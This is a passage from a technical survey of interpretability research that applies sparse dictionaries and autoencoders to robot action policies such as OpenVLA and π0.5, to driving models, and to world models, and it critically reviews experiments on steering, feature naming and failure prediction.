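A vision-language-action (VLA) policy usually begins as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text. Engineers then train it to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations of robot tasks, which is called imitation learning. Most of the game-playing agents above learned from reward, so they had to discover moves that worked, but a policy trained by imitation can do well in training just by memorising which movement followed which image. Much of the research on these policies is therefore about whether their features represent reusable skills or particular recordings.

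Two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear in most of the studies. OpenVLA has 7 billion weights and outputs each movement as seven tokens. Each token selects one of 256 intervals on a scale, such as how far to move along one axis. π0.5 combines a vision-language model called PaliGemma, its backbone, with a smaller network called the action expert. The backbone processes the camera images and the instruction. The action expert uses the backbone's stored results to turn random noise into a series of upcoming movements, which it outputs as ordinary numbers rather than tokens.

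Having words in the input therefore doesn't mean that features in the later layers can be read as words. Projecting a late OpenVLA feature onto the action tokens would yield intervals on a scale, and the action expert has no tokens to project onto. Earlier, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) projected directions inside two policies onto the language model's word tokens, found some related to speed and direction of motion, and used them to steer robots without a dictionary. Jin and colleagues tried this with π0.5 on a real arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. Steering with directions linked to the two colours did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips, and the results overlapped with those for random directions.

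### Near-perfect reconstructions that stop the robot

For their main experiments, Jin and colleagues fitted dictionaries to several layers of both policies, with about 64 features active at a time. They then ran each policy on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks, replacing one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction.

| Layer replaced | Variance explained | Success with reconstruction | Normal success |
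|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 95.8–97.8% | 96.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 95.8–97.2% | 96.4% |

Explained variance does not predict task success here. The π0.5 dictionary with the lowest explained variance, 95.9%, fully preserved the policy's performance, while the policy completed no tasks with the OpenVLA dictionary that had the highest. Grant and colleagues also found that OpenVLA's success fell to zero with reconstructions at every layer except the last.

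Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies output movements. A small error in an early layer of OpenVLA can grow as it passes through the later layers and make the policy select the wrong interval. In π0.5, a small error only shifts the movement slightly. Most failed OpenVLA runs ended with the arm almost still. The policy then received nearly the same image at the next step and output the same tiny movement again.

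The variance figure may also be misleading. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* excluded two tokens in OpenVLA whose vectors are far longer than the rest. With about 50 active features, its dictionary for layer 20 explained only about 80% of the variance in the remaining tokens. If the dictionaries in the table were fitted to data that included such long vectors, reproducing those vectors would account for most of the variance, even if the dictionaries reproduced the others poorly. Neither study tested this explanation.

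### Finding features through the arm's motion

Each dictionary has thousands of features, and testing a single feature requires running the robot many times, so Jin and colleagues needed a way to choose which ones to test. They defined events from the arm's movement, without looking at the features, then searched for features that changed at those events.

First, an algorithm picks keyframes in each run. It selects the fewest moments such that straight lines connecting the arm's positions at those moments stay close to its actual path. These tend to be moments when the arm changes direction, and a typical run has four to seven.

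The researchers then clustered keyframes from different runs of the same task by camera image, arm and gripper position, and progress through the run. Position alone would not distinguish grasping an object from releasing it, because a robot may do both in nearly the same place. The researchers kept only clusters that appeared in at least half of a task's runs, such as the moment of grasping a bowl.

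The researchers then scored each feature by how sharply its strength changes around these events. They took the five steps on either side of a keyframe, subtracted the feature's average strength, and compared the remaining curve with three shapes: a brief spike, a step up and a step down. A feature that jumps from 0 to 2 as the gripper closes scores well, while one with a constant strength of 10 scores zero. For comparison, they also ranked features by their average strength over whole runs and drew some live features at random.

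Because the events come from the arm's path, a feature's activity cannot influence what counts as an event. But the method misses anything that doesn't change the path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

#### Removing the selected features

The researchers removed the top features one at a time and kept the part of the activation that the dictionary did not reconstruct. The table shows the average change in success, in percentage points.

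| Where the feature was removed | Ranked by events | Ranked by average strength | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | −95.6 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | −81.2 | −96.4 | −7.1 |

In OpenVLA, the event ranking clearly found more influential features than the other methods. As with Maia-2, random features are a weak control because many are rarely active. But the features that were strongest on average also had a small effect, so the size of the change cannot fully explain the result.

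The two parts of π0.5, the backbone and the action expert, behave very differently. Removing any single feature from the backbone had little effect. Removing 16 random active features together did much more damage in early layers, cutting success on one suite from 97.8% to 8.0%, but had no clear effect at layer 16. The difference between layers fits the design, because the action expert reads stored results from every layer of the backbone, and editing a late layer leaves most of them unchanged.

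In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from working, whichever ranking was used. This shows how sensitive the expert is, but reveals little about what the features represent. The failures are also partly due to removing the feature for the whole run. On 12 tasks, using only starting positions from which the policy normally succeeded, the success rate was 16.7% when a feature was removed for the whole run and 71.1% when it was removed only for the last 30 steps before the normal finishing time.

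A further control weakens the case for sparse features. Jin and colleagues compared partially suppressing one selected feature with making equally large changes along other directions. At layer 17 of the action expert, the success rate was 77.0% with the feature partially suppressed, 79.5% with a change along a principal component (a direction found by a much older method), 89.0% with a change along a random direction, and 99.0% with no edit. In OpenVLA, none of these smaller edits had a measurable effect, so the 19.2-point drop has not been compared with the effect of an equally large change along another direction.

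The selected features also affect more than the events used to select them. Removing a feature chosen from an event in one task lowered OpenVLA's success by 17.8 points on that task and by 17.3 points on a different one. This suggests that the feature contributes to something the tasks share, such as reaching or grasping, so a name like "grasping the cream cheese" would be too narrow.

#### Lifting a bowl higher

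Success rates don't show how a robot's movement changes, so Jin and colleagues also measured how high it lifted a bowl. On each of two tasks, they tested three ranked features and three random ones from the action expert. The robot lifted the bowl higher when they strengthened either of two features. At 1.5 times normal strength, one of the random features added 6.1 cm and the other feature added 7.2 cm, and the robot completed all its runs. Ranked features were therefore not clearly more likely than random ones to control lift, although six features per task are too few to be sure.

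In a later test, strengthening another feature had less effect. Raising it to 1.5 times its normal strength added only 0.9 cm to the lift, and doubling it added even less. Removing it lowered the lift by 14 cm and made all 30 runs fail. Under an unrelated instruction, strengthening the feature did not make the robot lift the bowl more. The feature is therefore necessary for the lift in this task, but strengthening it is not enough to make the robot lift.

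The researchers also trained dictionaries from different random starts and compared the top five event-ranked features in each. Any two dictionaries shared zero to two of these features. Removing each dictionary's top features still had a large effect in the action expert, so the overall finding is more stable than any individual feature.

### Reusable skills or memorised recordings?

Event ranking tests whether a feature matters, but not whether it describes a skill the policy could use elsewhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate general features from memorised ones. They define a general feature as one that responds to the same kind of event, such as grasping an object, in many episodes, and a memorised feature as one that responds to a single episode, scene or narrow version of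 a task.

They averaged the vectors from each time step into one before fitting their dictionaries, then calculated four statistics for each feature. Coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature is active. The number of onsets counts how often it switches on in those episodes. The other two are its peak strength and the share of an episode that each activation lasts. From 15 general and 15 memorised features that they had labelled by hand, they trained a classifier. For LIBERO, its score is:

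score = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak − 0.36 × duration

A positive score means the feature is more likely to be general. The researchers applied this classifier to publicly available versions of OpenVLA and π0.5 trained on LIBERO data. They fitted a separate classifier for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings.

| Policy and training data | Features classified | General | Memorised |
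|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. That would agree with the CoinRun result, where agents trained on more levels had more interpretable features. But some of the difference in the table may come from the two classifiers, which have different weights and so apply different standards. For example, a hypothetical feature that is active once in every episode, for a tenth of the episode, with a peak strength of 0.5, has a 43% chance of being general according to the LIBERO classifier and 80% according to the DROID classifier.

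The same example shows that the method can label a feature "memorised" even though it is active in every episode. This could happen to a feature that marks the end of a task, which occurs only once per episode. The researchers say that features active only at the beginning or end of episodes fit their two categories poorly. The classifier got all 30 LIBERO examples right when tested on each in turn, but this is weak support because the researchers had used the same statistics to assign the labels and had left out ambiguous features.

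Features classed as memorised can still be interpretable. The researchers judged 95 of a random sample of 120 features interpretable, including some tied to a particular scene. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics but splits the general features into those that describe the current situation and those that predict a later state or movement.

#### Steering with general features

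Some of the general features have clear activation patterns. One becomes active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. Another is active while the robot carries an object and grows stronger as the robot nears its destination. Swann and colleagues added each feature's direction to the activations during simulated runs, using three tasks per feature. When they added the first feature's direction, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up. When they added the second's, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination.

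Both effects fit the names, and neither is an obvious result of general damage to the policy. However, the evidence is only a few runs, with no success rate or comparison with random features. The researchers also report that many features with clear activation patterns had little or unpredictable effect when used for steering.

In 2025, Khan and colleagues used a method that avoids searching for a single feature with the right meaning. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the method compares pairs of inputs that call for different actions and derives steering directions from the differences in their dictionary codes. Such a direction can combine many features, and Swann and colleagues note that Khan's team did not examine whether the individual features were interpretable.

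#### An object or a place?

A feature that seems to represent a basket may instead represent the place where the basket usually stands, as with the power-ups in Ms. Pacman's fixed maze. Grant and colleagues point out that the two are hard to distinguish by steering, because the robot would go to the same place in either case.

The researchers therefore recorded all the activations at chosen layers during one task and wrote them into the policy while it faced a different scene. π0.5 followed the path from the original task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. If the activations represented the task in general terms, it should have adapted its movement to the new scene. In a test on a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs, and closed its gripper on nothing if no other block was there.

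The effect was weaker in other policies, at about 52% in SmolVLA and 57% in GR00T N1.5. These experiments show that much of the information in π0.5's action expert concerns fixed positions, but they replaced whole layers, so they don't show what any particular feature represents. Grant and colleagues named 79 concepts in their own dictionaries by comparing feature activity in tasks with and without each concept. This comparison can't tell whether a feature represents an object or the object's usual position unless the recordings vary that position.

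How researchers fit the dictionary also affects the outcome. Averaging over tokens ruined π0.5 in the experiment described at the start, but X-VLA and one part of GR00T kept working with averaged codes if the researchers added the reconstruction's change to the original activation instead of replacing the activation. A dictionary design tested on one policy may therefore not suit another.

### Can features warn that a run will fail?

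A warning system needs features that predict failure, whether or not the policy uses them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* studied 500 runs of OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome from the average feature strengths over the last 40 steps. They evaluated the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

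The AUROC across all time steps of 95 held-out runs was 0.81 with features and 0.80 with the original activations, so the dictionary lost little of the information needed for this prediction. Jin and colleagues found a larger loss in OpenVLA's last layer, where classifiers on the same suite reached 79.1% balanced accuracy with features and 89.3% with activations.

A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. To find the point of no return, the researchers restored saved simulation states and ran the policy four times from each, with some randomness in its movements. They set this point at the earliest tested state after which almost no continuation succeeded. Before that point, failure prediction had an AUROC of 0.71 with features and 0.65 with activations, with overlapping confidence intervals. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful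 runs. A stricter one reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

Much of this early performance could come from recognising the task, since success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for placing a book in a caddy. Ranking the 500 runs only by their task's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The study compares its classifiers with a rule that predicts the more common outcome at each time step, regardless of the task. Comparing runs within each task would show how much the features reveal about how a particular run is going.

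The same problem affects individual features. The researchers looked for features whose 30 most strongly activating runs nearly all failed. For three of the four features they examined most closely, all 30 runs came from the moka pot task. Since 88% of runs on that task fail, a feature that only recognised moka pots should have about 26 failures among its top 30, and these features had 29. Feature 480 also had 29 failures, but it is more convincing because its top runs came from four tasks. In several of those runs, the arm had stalled near the object it was supposed to pick up.

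A vision-language model then described what happened when each feature became more active. Another model used these descriptions to predict the features' activity in clips that hadn't been used to write them. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions taken from other features. Scores varied widely, and the description of feature 850, an open gripper approaching a moka pot, scored 0.42, which is worse than chance. The researchers treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

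#### Names chosen by a fixed rule

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses stricter rules for naming features. The researchers listed concepts before they examined any features. Some concepts describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next decision, such as "gripper closes next". The researchers named a feature only if it matched a concept with at least 90% precision and at least 5% recall, and did so again on new runs.

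In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features, depending on the suite, still fit their names when tested from new starting positions. No individual neuron, random direction or feature from an untrained copy of the policy did. In simulations with π0.5, the dictionary covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, while single coordinates of the activations covered 13 to 16.

The researchers argue that Swann and colleagues found so few general features because they averaged over tokens and named features by inspection. But the OpenVLA results do not clearly contradict the earlier ones. At most 59 of 16,384 features (about 0.4%) kept a name, close to the share Swann and colleagues classified as general. The studies also measure different things, since a feature may be general without matching any concept on the list.

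For 12 of 14 motion concepts, steering OpenVLA by fixing one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength made the arm move in the named direction on 92% to 100% of steps, up from 25% or less. Fixing other features at the same multiple raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points. The selected features worked about as well as directions trained on labelled movements, although the dictionary was fitted without labels.

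In π0.5, strengthening a feature had the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. The feature's activity predicted movement along the positive x-axis, but when the researchers fixed it at a high strength, such movement fell from 36% of steps to 6%. With random features, the figure was 48%. Directions from supervised probes also pointed against the direction that would have increased the movement. The researchers conclude that the name is correct and that π0.5 encodes its decisions in an inverted way. But the name is correct only as a description of when the feature is active, not of what happens when it is strengthened.

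#### From a warning to a diagnosis

The same study built a failure alarm from the recent activity of the named features. For π0.5 in simulation, its AUROC was 0.991, compared with 0.988 for an alarm based on all the activations. It caught 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful runs, while the other alarm caught 95% with 6% false alarms. The difference in AUROC is within the margin of error, so the features' main advantage is that they might explain the warning. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the alarm can report that the policy is closing the gripper too early.

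These explanations are less reliable than the warnings. A language model turned each record of active features into a short diagnosis, and it identified the correct failure type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same records got 16 right. On a real robot, the standard version of the alarm had an AUROC of 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, neither clearly better than chance. Operators had stopped failing runs about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little of each failure to detect.

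### Features with more than one dimension

Some of the quantities a robot must track don't fit a feature with a single strength. The position of a gripper, for example, has three coordinates. A sparse autoencoder may divide the possible positions into regions and use a different feature for each. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single features with blocks. A block with three directions adds this to the reconstruction:

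z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃

The three numbers in a block may be positive or negative, and the method keeps or drops them together. The length of the vector they form measures how strongly the block is active, and their relative values can represent something such as a position. One block in π0.5 responded to containers in both images and text, with different containers in different regions of the block. Using blocks could help with the problem in Heist, where a feature's strength carried part of its meaning, because researchers would look at the whole range of values instead of only the highest.

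The researchers trained blocks and ordinary features on the same 52 million vectors, without averaging over tokens, to make the comparison fair. They then placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to pick up one, and looked for the smallest set of edits that would redirect it to the other. For reference, they measured the effect of copying in activations from a run whose instruction named the other object. Recovery is the share of that effect that the edits reproduced in new scenes.

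| What the edit changes | Blocks needed | Recovery | SAE features needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Where the object appears in the image | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| The position to reach for | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer edits than ordinary features in two of the three cases, but each block contains three numbers. The image edit changed about 61 numbers with blocks and 36 with ordinary features, and the ordinary features also worked better.

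Blocks had a clearer advantage when the robot carried out the whole task. The researchers edited the word for the object, so that a robot told to pick up an apple would fetch a banana. With blocks, it put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials, compared with 75.0% for ordinary features. The objects and basket were placed at random in every trial, so features tied to fixed places could not have produced these results. This is some of the best evidence that a robot policy has features for kinds of object, even though much of π0.5's action expert seems to encode positions.

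#### Removing a habit from the training data

The same study used a block to find the demonstrations that had taught π0.5 to recover from failed grasps. The block became active when the gripper missed an object, and the researchers found such moments in about 6.5% of the DROID episodes. They then retrained the policy, ignoring the movements recorded around those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens.

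To test the new policy, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. In the results table, the new policy averaged 12.9 seconds, up from 3.1 for the original. The main text gives 14.3 and 1.9 seconds, apparently from fewer trials. Ignoring the same amount of randomly chosen data gave an average of 4.3 seconds in the table, and the best alternative method gave 5.7. On undisturbed tasks, the new policy succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 90% for the original.

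This experiment tests the block's name without editing activations. If the block had responded only to closed grippers or a certain camera view, ignoring the data it selected would probably not have delayed recovery so much more than the other methods did. However, the experiment measures only gripper reopening, which is one part of recovering from a failed grasp.

### Driving policies

End-to-end driving models turn camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "left" directly into a path for the car. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies models that score many candidate paths. Separate outputs estimate whether a path avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area, obeys traffic lights and makes progress. Each output corresponds to a named aspect of driving, unlike the motor commands of a robot arm, so researchers can at least say which aspect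 a feature affects.

They fitted dictionaries to the layer just before the scores, which has one vector for each candidate path. They judged each dictionary by how well it reconstructed those vectors and how well its features represented the car's speed, acceleration and command. They also penalised dictionaries whose features made it easy to identify which recorded drive a scene came from. This penalty addresses the memorisation that Swann and colleagues found in robot policies, but the other checks favour dictionaries that represent quantities the researchers already know.

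To name a feature, Motzkus and Bernhard collected the scenes in which it was most active and those in which it contributed most to the model's scores. The two sets can differ, since a feature may respond strongly to parked cars without affecting the path in most scenes. Maps over the camera image showed which areas activated the feature.

The contribution of a feature to a score is approximately:

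(change in the score per unit of strength) × (strength in this scene − average strength)

As an invented example, suppose each unit of a feature lowers the traffic-light score by 0.3, and the feature's strength is 2 in one scene and 0.5 on average. Its contribution in that scene is −0.3 × (2 − 0.5) = −0.45. This calculation is fast enough to run on every feature, but it is an approximation. For the most influential features, the researchers then set the strength to its average and measured the actual change in the scores.

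They also suppressed features associated with driving errors. Without retraining, this improved the models' results for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, so the features affect the choice of path. The improvement is weaker evidence that the features' names are accurate, because suppressing any feature that favours bad paths should help, whatever it represents. A more specific test would be to predict from a feature's name in which scenes suppressing it should change the path.

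Better scores may not carry over fully to actual driving, because the benchmarks commonly used for these models, such as NAVSIM, are open-loop. They score a planned path without letting the model drive, so its earlier choices don't affect the situations it has to handle later.

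## What do dictionaries find in world models?

Editing a feature in a world model gives researchers more to check than editing one in a policy, because they can see how the model's predictions change and not only how an agent acts. If a feature represents a wall in a game, removing it should make the wall disappear from the predicted frames and change nothing else. Researchers can run this test without a robot or a running game, and repeat it from the same starting point with the same actions.

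World models also use their own predictions as input for later ones, so the effect of an edit may last or may fade within a few frames. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both the immediate and the lasting effect. In an example from CoinRun, a world model called STORM predicted 72.2% of the terrain correctly. Replacing some of its internal values for a single step with values computed from the real frame raised accuracy to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. None of the ten other editing methods the paper tested uses a sparse dictionary, and dictionary studies of world models do not yet appear to have followed an edit through later predictions in this way.

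### Driving world models

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries to three networks that both predict video and plan a car's path: DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. They left the networks unchanged and recorded the vectors for image patches at three layers of each, using up to 68,538 driving scenes. The driving policies that Motzkus and Bernhard studied, by contrast, only score candidate paths.

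The dictionary groups directions into blocks, as in the robot study that redirected an arm from an apple to a banana, so that a single block might represent both a car and the way it faces. It has 1,024 blocks of four directions each, with 64 blocks active at each patch.

Earlier block dictionaries rebuild each patch separately, although a road covers many patches. In the new design, called spatialBSF, the contribution of block b at patch p is:

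D_b (θ₀ z_p + θ₁ n_p)

Here z_p holds the block's four coefficients at that patch, n_p is a weighted sum of its coefficients at neighbouring patches, and D_b converts the result into an activation. Training sets θ₀ and θ₁ separately for each block, so a road block can spread further than a traffic-light block. After its first estimate, the encoder rebuilds the activation, measures the error, adjusts the coefficients and selects 64 blocks again. In a smaller training run, this second pass raised the explained variance from 60% to 67%.

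With all the training data, spatialBSF explained 75.5% of the variance, against 68.0% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours block methods like spatialBSF, which use 256 numbers per patch while the autoencoder uses 64. An earlier block method explained 75.1% and was slightly better at reconstructing the change from one observation to the next (56.6%, against 56.1% for spatialBSF). All the dictionaries reconstructed these changes less well than they reconstructed the activations, which is a drawback for studying how a network predicts change.

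#### Matching blocks to a scene

To name the blocks, Tao and colleagues built EARS-Graph, which describes a camera image as a set of objects with properties and relations, such as two cars sharing a lane. Software used maps and existing image-recognition networks to generate these descriptions for 300 images from 50 drives. For each layer, the researchers then found the block that best matched the areas containing cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights, and calculated its F1 score on other drives.

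The scores averaged 0.348 for spatialBSF and 0.238 for the ordinary autoencoder. However, a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes, reached 0.337 with single features. Roads also raise the spatialBSF average, since the best road blocks scored 0.675 and the other three kinds of object averaged about 0.24. A block can therefore match cars better than any other block in its layer and still detect them poorly.

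The spatial design seems to help with roads. Shuffling which patches counted as neighbours lowered the road score from 0.675 to 0.506.

Tao and colleagues also report an overall index of eleven tasks, on which spatialBSF scored 0.589 and the ordinary autoencoder 0.540. Only four of the tasks test individual blocks. The other seven, such as telling moving cars from stationary ones, use classifiers trained on the whole reconstruction. They therefore measure how much information the dictionary keeps, without identifying what any block represents.

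#### Two avoided collisions

The researchers then edited SimWAM in two scenes where its planned path led to a collision in simulation.

| | Collision with a box truck | Collision with a UPS truck |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 460, the best match for cars in layer 15 | 952, the third-best match for roads in layer 7 |
| Edit | Add a direction within the block | Remove the block's contribution |
| Size of the change, relative to the original activations | 10.34 | 2.54 |
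| New plan | Slower approach | Slower approach on a different path |
| Progress score | 1.00 | About 0.75 |

Both edits prevented the collision in three runs with different random noise, and the new plans passed checks on road position, driving direction and comfort. The effects also fit the blocks' names. Strengthening a car block should make the car more cautious. Block 952 tends to be stronger when the lane ahead is clear (a correlation of 0.64), so removing it might make the lane seem obstructed.

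But Tao and colleagues found both edits through exploratory searches on scenes from the data used to choose the blocks. The changes were also several times larger than the activations themselves. Disturbing the network that much might make the vehicle slow down regardless of what the edited block represents, and slowing down would help it avoid a truck. Equally large edits to unrelated blocks would help settle this, but the researchers leave the specificity of the edits to future work.

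SimWAM plans its path from the current image without generating future video, so the experiment tested the blocks by their effect on the plan, as one would with a policy. DriveWAM does generate future frames. A more direct test would be to add a car block to an empty part of the road in DriveWAM and check whether a car appears in the predicted frames.

### Connections in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) use "world model" in a different sense, to mean a network's internal map of its task. They trained transformers to predict the next item in mazes written as text. Each text lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, separated by semicolons, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path. The transformers learned from correct solutions and never received a reward, so they are not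 reinforcement-learning agents.

Two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. A sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features was fitted to each network's activations after the first of its six layers. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not change the networks' behaviour.

To find the features that represent connections, the researchers trained decision trees to predict each connection from the features active at the semicolon after it. Comparing mazes with and without a connection did not always work, because opening a connection can also change the solution and therefore the features that represent the path. In Terry, one feature was enough for each connection. In Stan, each connection had two, one specific to that connection and one that was active for all of them.

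The first layer provides independent support for these features. Parts of it copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows, and in Stan the directions they write closely match the autoencoder's features once the shared feature is taken into account.

#### Opening and closing a passage

Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had recorded, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then gave the correct path for the altered maze. This test is strict because the feature's name determines which path the network should give.

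Adding connections worked in 35% of cases for Stan. Removing them always failed because the test mazes included an extra connection to remove, which made their texts longer than any Stan had trained on. Stan could not handle longer texts, so the failure was unrelated to the features. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers switched it on inside the network, though it failed when the same connection was in the text. Terry could handle longer texts, and adding still worked better than removing.

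Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. The design of the edits may also explain part of the difference. A fully connected 5-by-5 maze without loops has 24 connections, so adding one writes the feature at full strength at about 24 semicolons, while removing one erases it at a single semicolon. The cells of the removed connection also remain in the text, where later layers can still use them.

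### Building a sparse code into the model

Researchers can train a world model to have sparse activations instead of fitting a dictionary to it afterwards. *SparseJEPA* (2025) proposed doing this with a sparsity penalty. *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse activations make the future easier to predict.

LpWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image into a code, and a predictor estimates the next code from the current one and an action. The model never rebuilds the image. If training rewarded only accurate prediction, the encoder could output the same code for every image, so a second term controls how the codes are distributed. In LeWM, an earlier model, this term favours codes in which almost every number is non-zero. LpWM sets negative numbers in the code to zero and favours codes with many exact zeros.

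An extreme case shows why this might help. Suppose a square world has 100 cells and the code has one unit for each. An action is then a table of which cell leads to which, so a linear predictor is enough however complicated the movement is. The drawback is that halving the width of the cells multiplies the number of units by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. LpWM is a compromise in which many units can be active at once.

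Kuang and colleagues planned by searching for actions whose predicted result was close to the code of a goal image. The table shows how much LpWM's success rate exceeded LeWM's on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block.

| Predictor | Advantage of the sparse code |
|---|---|
| Linear, using one frame | None, as both models fail |
| Linear, using three frames | 11–23 percentage points |
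| Linear with one non-linear step | 24–57 percentage points |
| The same, with weights that depend on the state | 36–45 percentage points |
| Transformer with one or six layers | Little or none |

Sparsity therefore helped predictors of intermediate power and made no clear difference to powerful ones. On an easier task, even the simplest linear predictor succeeded almost every time with either code.

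#### Which units are active, and how strongly

Kuang and colleagues then asked what the code represents. They built a navigation task with several zones that each pushed the agent differently. The set of active units stayed similar within a zone and changed sharply at its border, even when the zones looked identical, so the model must have learned the zones from how the agent moved. A probe could identify the zone from the active set alone with 94–99% accuracy, but the strengths of the units gave a better estimate of the agent's exact position than the active set did.

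This split did not appear by itself in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Changes in the active set correlated strongly with the arm's motion (0.87) but hardly at all with contact with the cube (0.05). When the researchers added a training term that penalises changes in the active set between frames, the correlation with contact rose to 0.61 and planning success stayed the same. The term made the code easier to interpret, but planning evidently did not require a code organised around contact.

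LpWM's code is also much less sparse than those of most dictionaries, with about 30–65% of its units active at a time. Kuang and colleagues interpret the active set as a whole and do not name individual units.

### Separating mixed variables

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) aims to make each number in a world model's code correspond to one variable in the world. It starts from LeJEPA, a training method that favours codes with a Gaussian distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA can recover the variables behind the images, up to a rotation, if and only if those variables are Gaussian.

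Suppose c is the position of a cup and k the position of a knife. A rotated code might contain (c + k)/√2 and (c − k)/√2. Changing either of these numbers moves both objects, but the two numbers hold the same information and have the same distribution as c and k, so the code's statistics don't show that they are mixed.

DSReg finds the right rotation from how the code relates to the image. Say the cup affects three pixels and the knife three others, each with an effect of size 1. If each object has its own variable, the effects add up to 6. If the variables mix the two objects, each variable affects all six pixels by 0.71, and the total is about 8.5. DSReg estimates these effects around many sample images and chooses the rotation with the smallest total. It needs neither labels nor a network that rebuilds the image.

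Zheng and colleagues prove that the underlying criterion, which counts effects rather than summing their sizes, recovers every variable up to sign and order. The proof requires that no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and that their effects do not systematically cancel out. One variable's set of pixels may contain another's, so the method can handle lighting that affects the whole image. On encoders trained from rendered images, DSReg did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true values, while older methods that used only the code left the variables mixed.

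All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes. The Gaussian assumption is a poor fit for contact between two objects, which is either present or absent. DSReg only rotates the code, so it cannot separate more variables than the code has dimensions. Dictionaries with extra features address this problem.

#### What a built-in code cannot explain

LpWM's sparse code is built into the model, and its predictor takes the code directly as input, so an edit to the code changes exactly what the predictor receives. There is no reconstruction step that could fail the way OpenVLA's did.

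The drawback is that the results describe only the new model, which was trained with sparsity. LpWM's separation of zones from positions is no evidence that a world model trained without sparsity does the same. DSReg is a partial exception because it can process an already trained model, provided that the model recovers the world's variables up to a linear mixture. The sparse code is also only one layer, and the computations inside the encoder and the predictor remain as hard to interpret as before.

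### V-JEPA, IRIS and Dreamer

Researchers have rarely applied dictionary learning to the best-known families of world models. There appear to be no published dictionary-learning studies of Dreamer or IRIS models, and the work on V-JEPA is preliminary.

V-JEPA learns by predicting representations of hidden parts of a video. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from the encoder of V-JEPA 2, using first-person clips, in some of which an object changes, for example in shape. Classifiers detected the changes with an AUROC of 0.751 from the features and 0.702 from the original activations. The classifier that used the features had 16 times as many inputs per clip, and the two classifiers were trained differently, so the gain may have little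 to do with the features' quality.

Tjitrahardja then examined the ten features whose activity rose most around the moment of change, and tentatively named five of them, each on the basis of five clips. The clearest was active when a hand shifted its grip on an object. Across all 16,384 features in the dictionary, the strongest correlation between when a feature peaked and when the change occurred was 0.15, hardly more than would be expected by chance from that many features.

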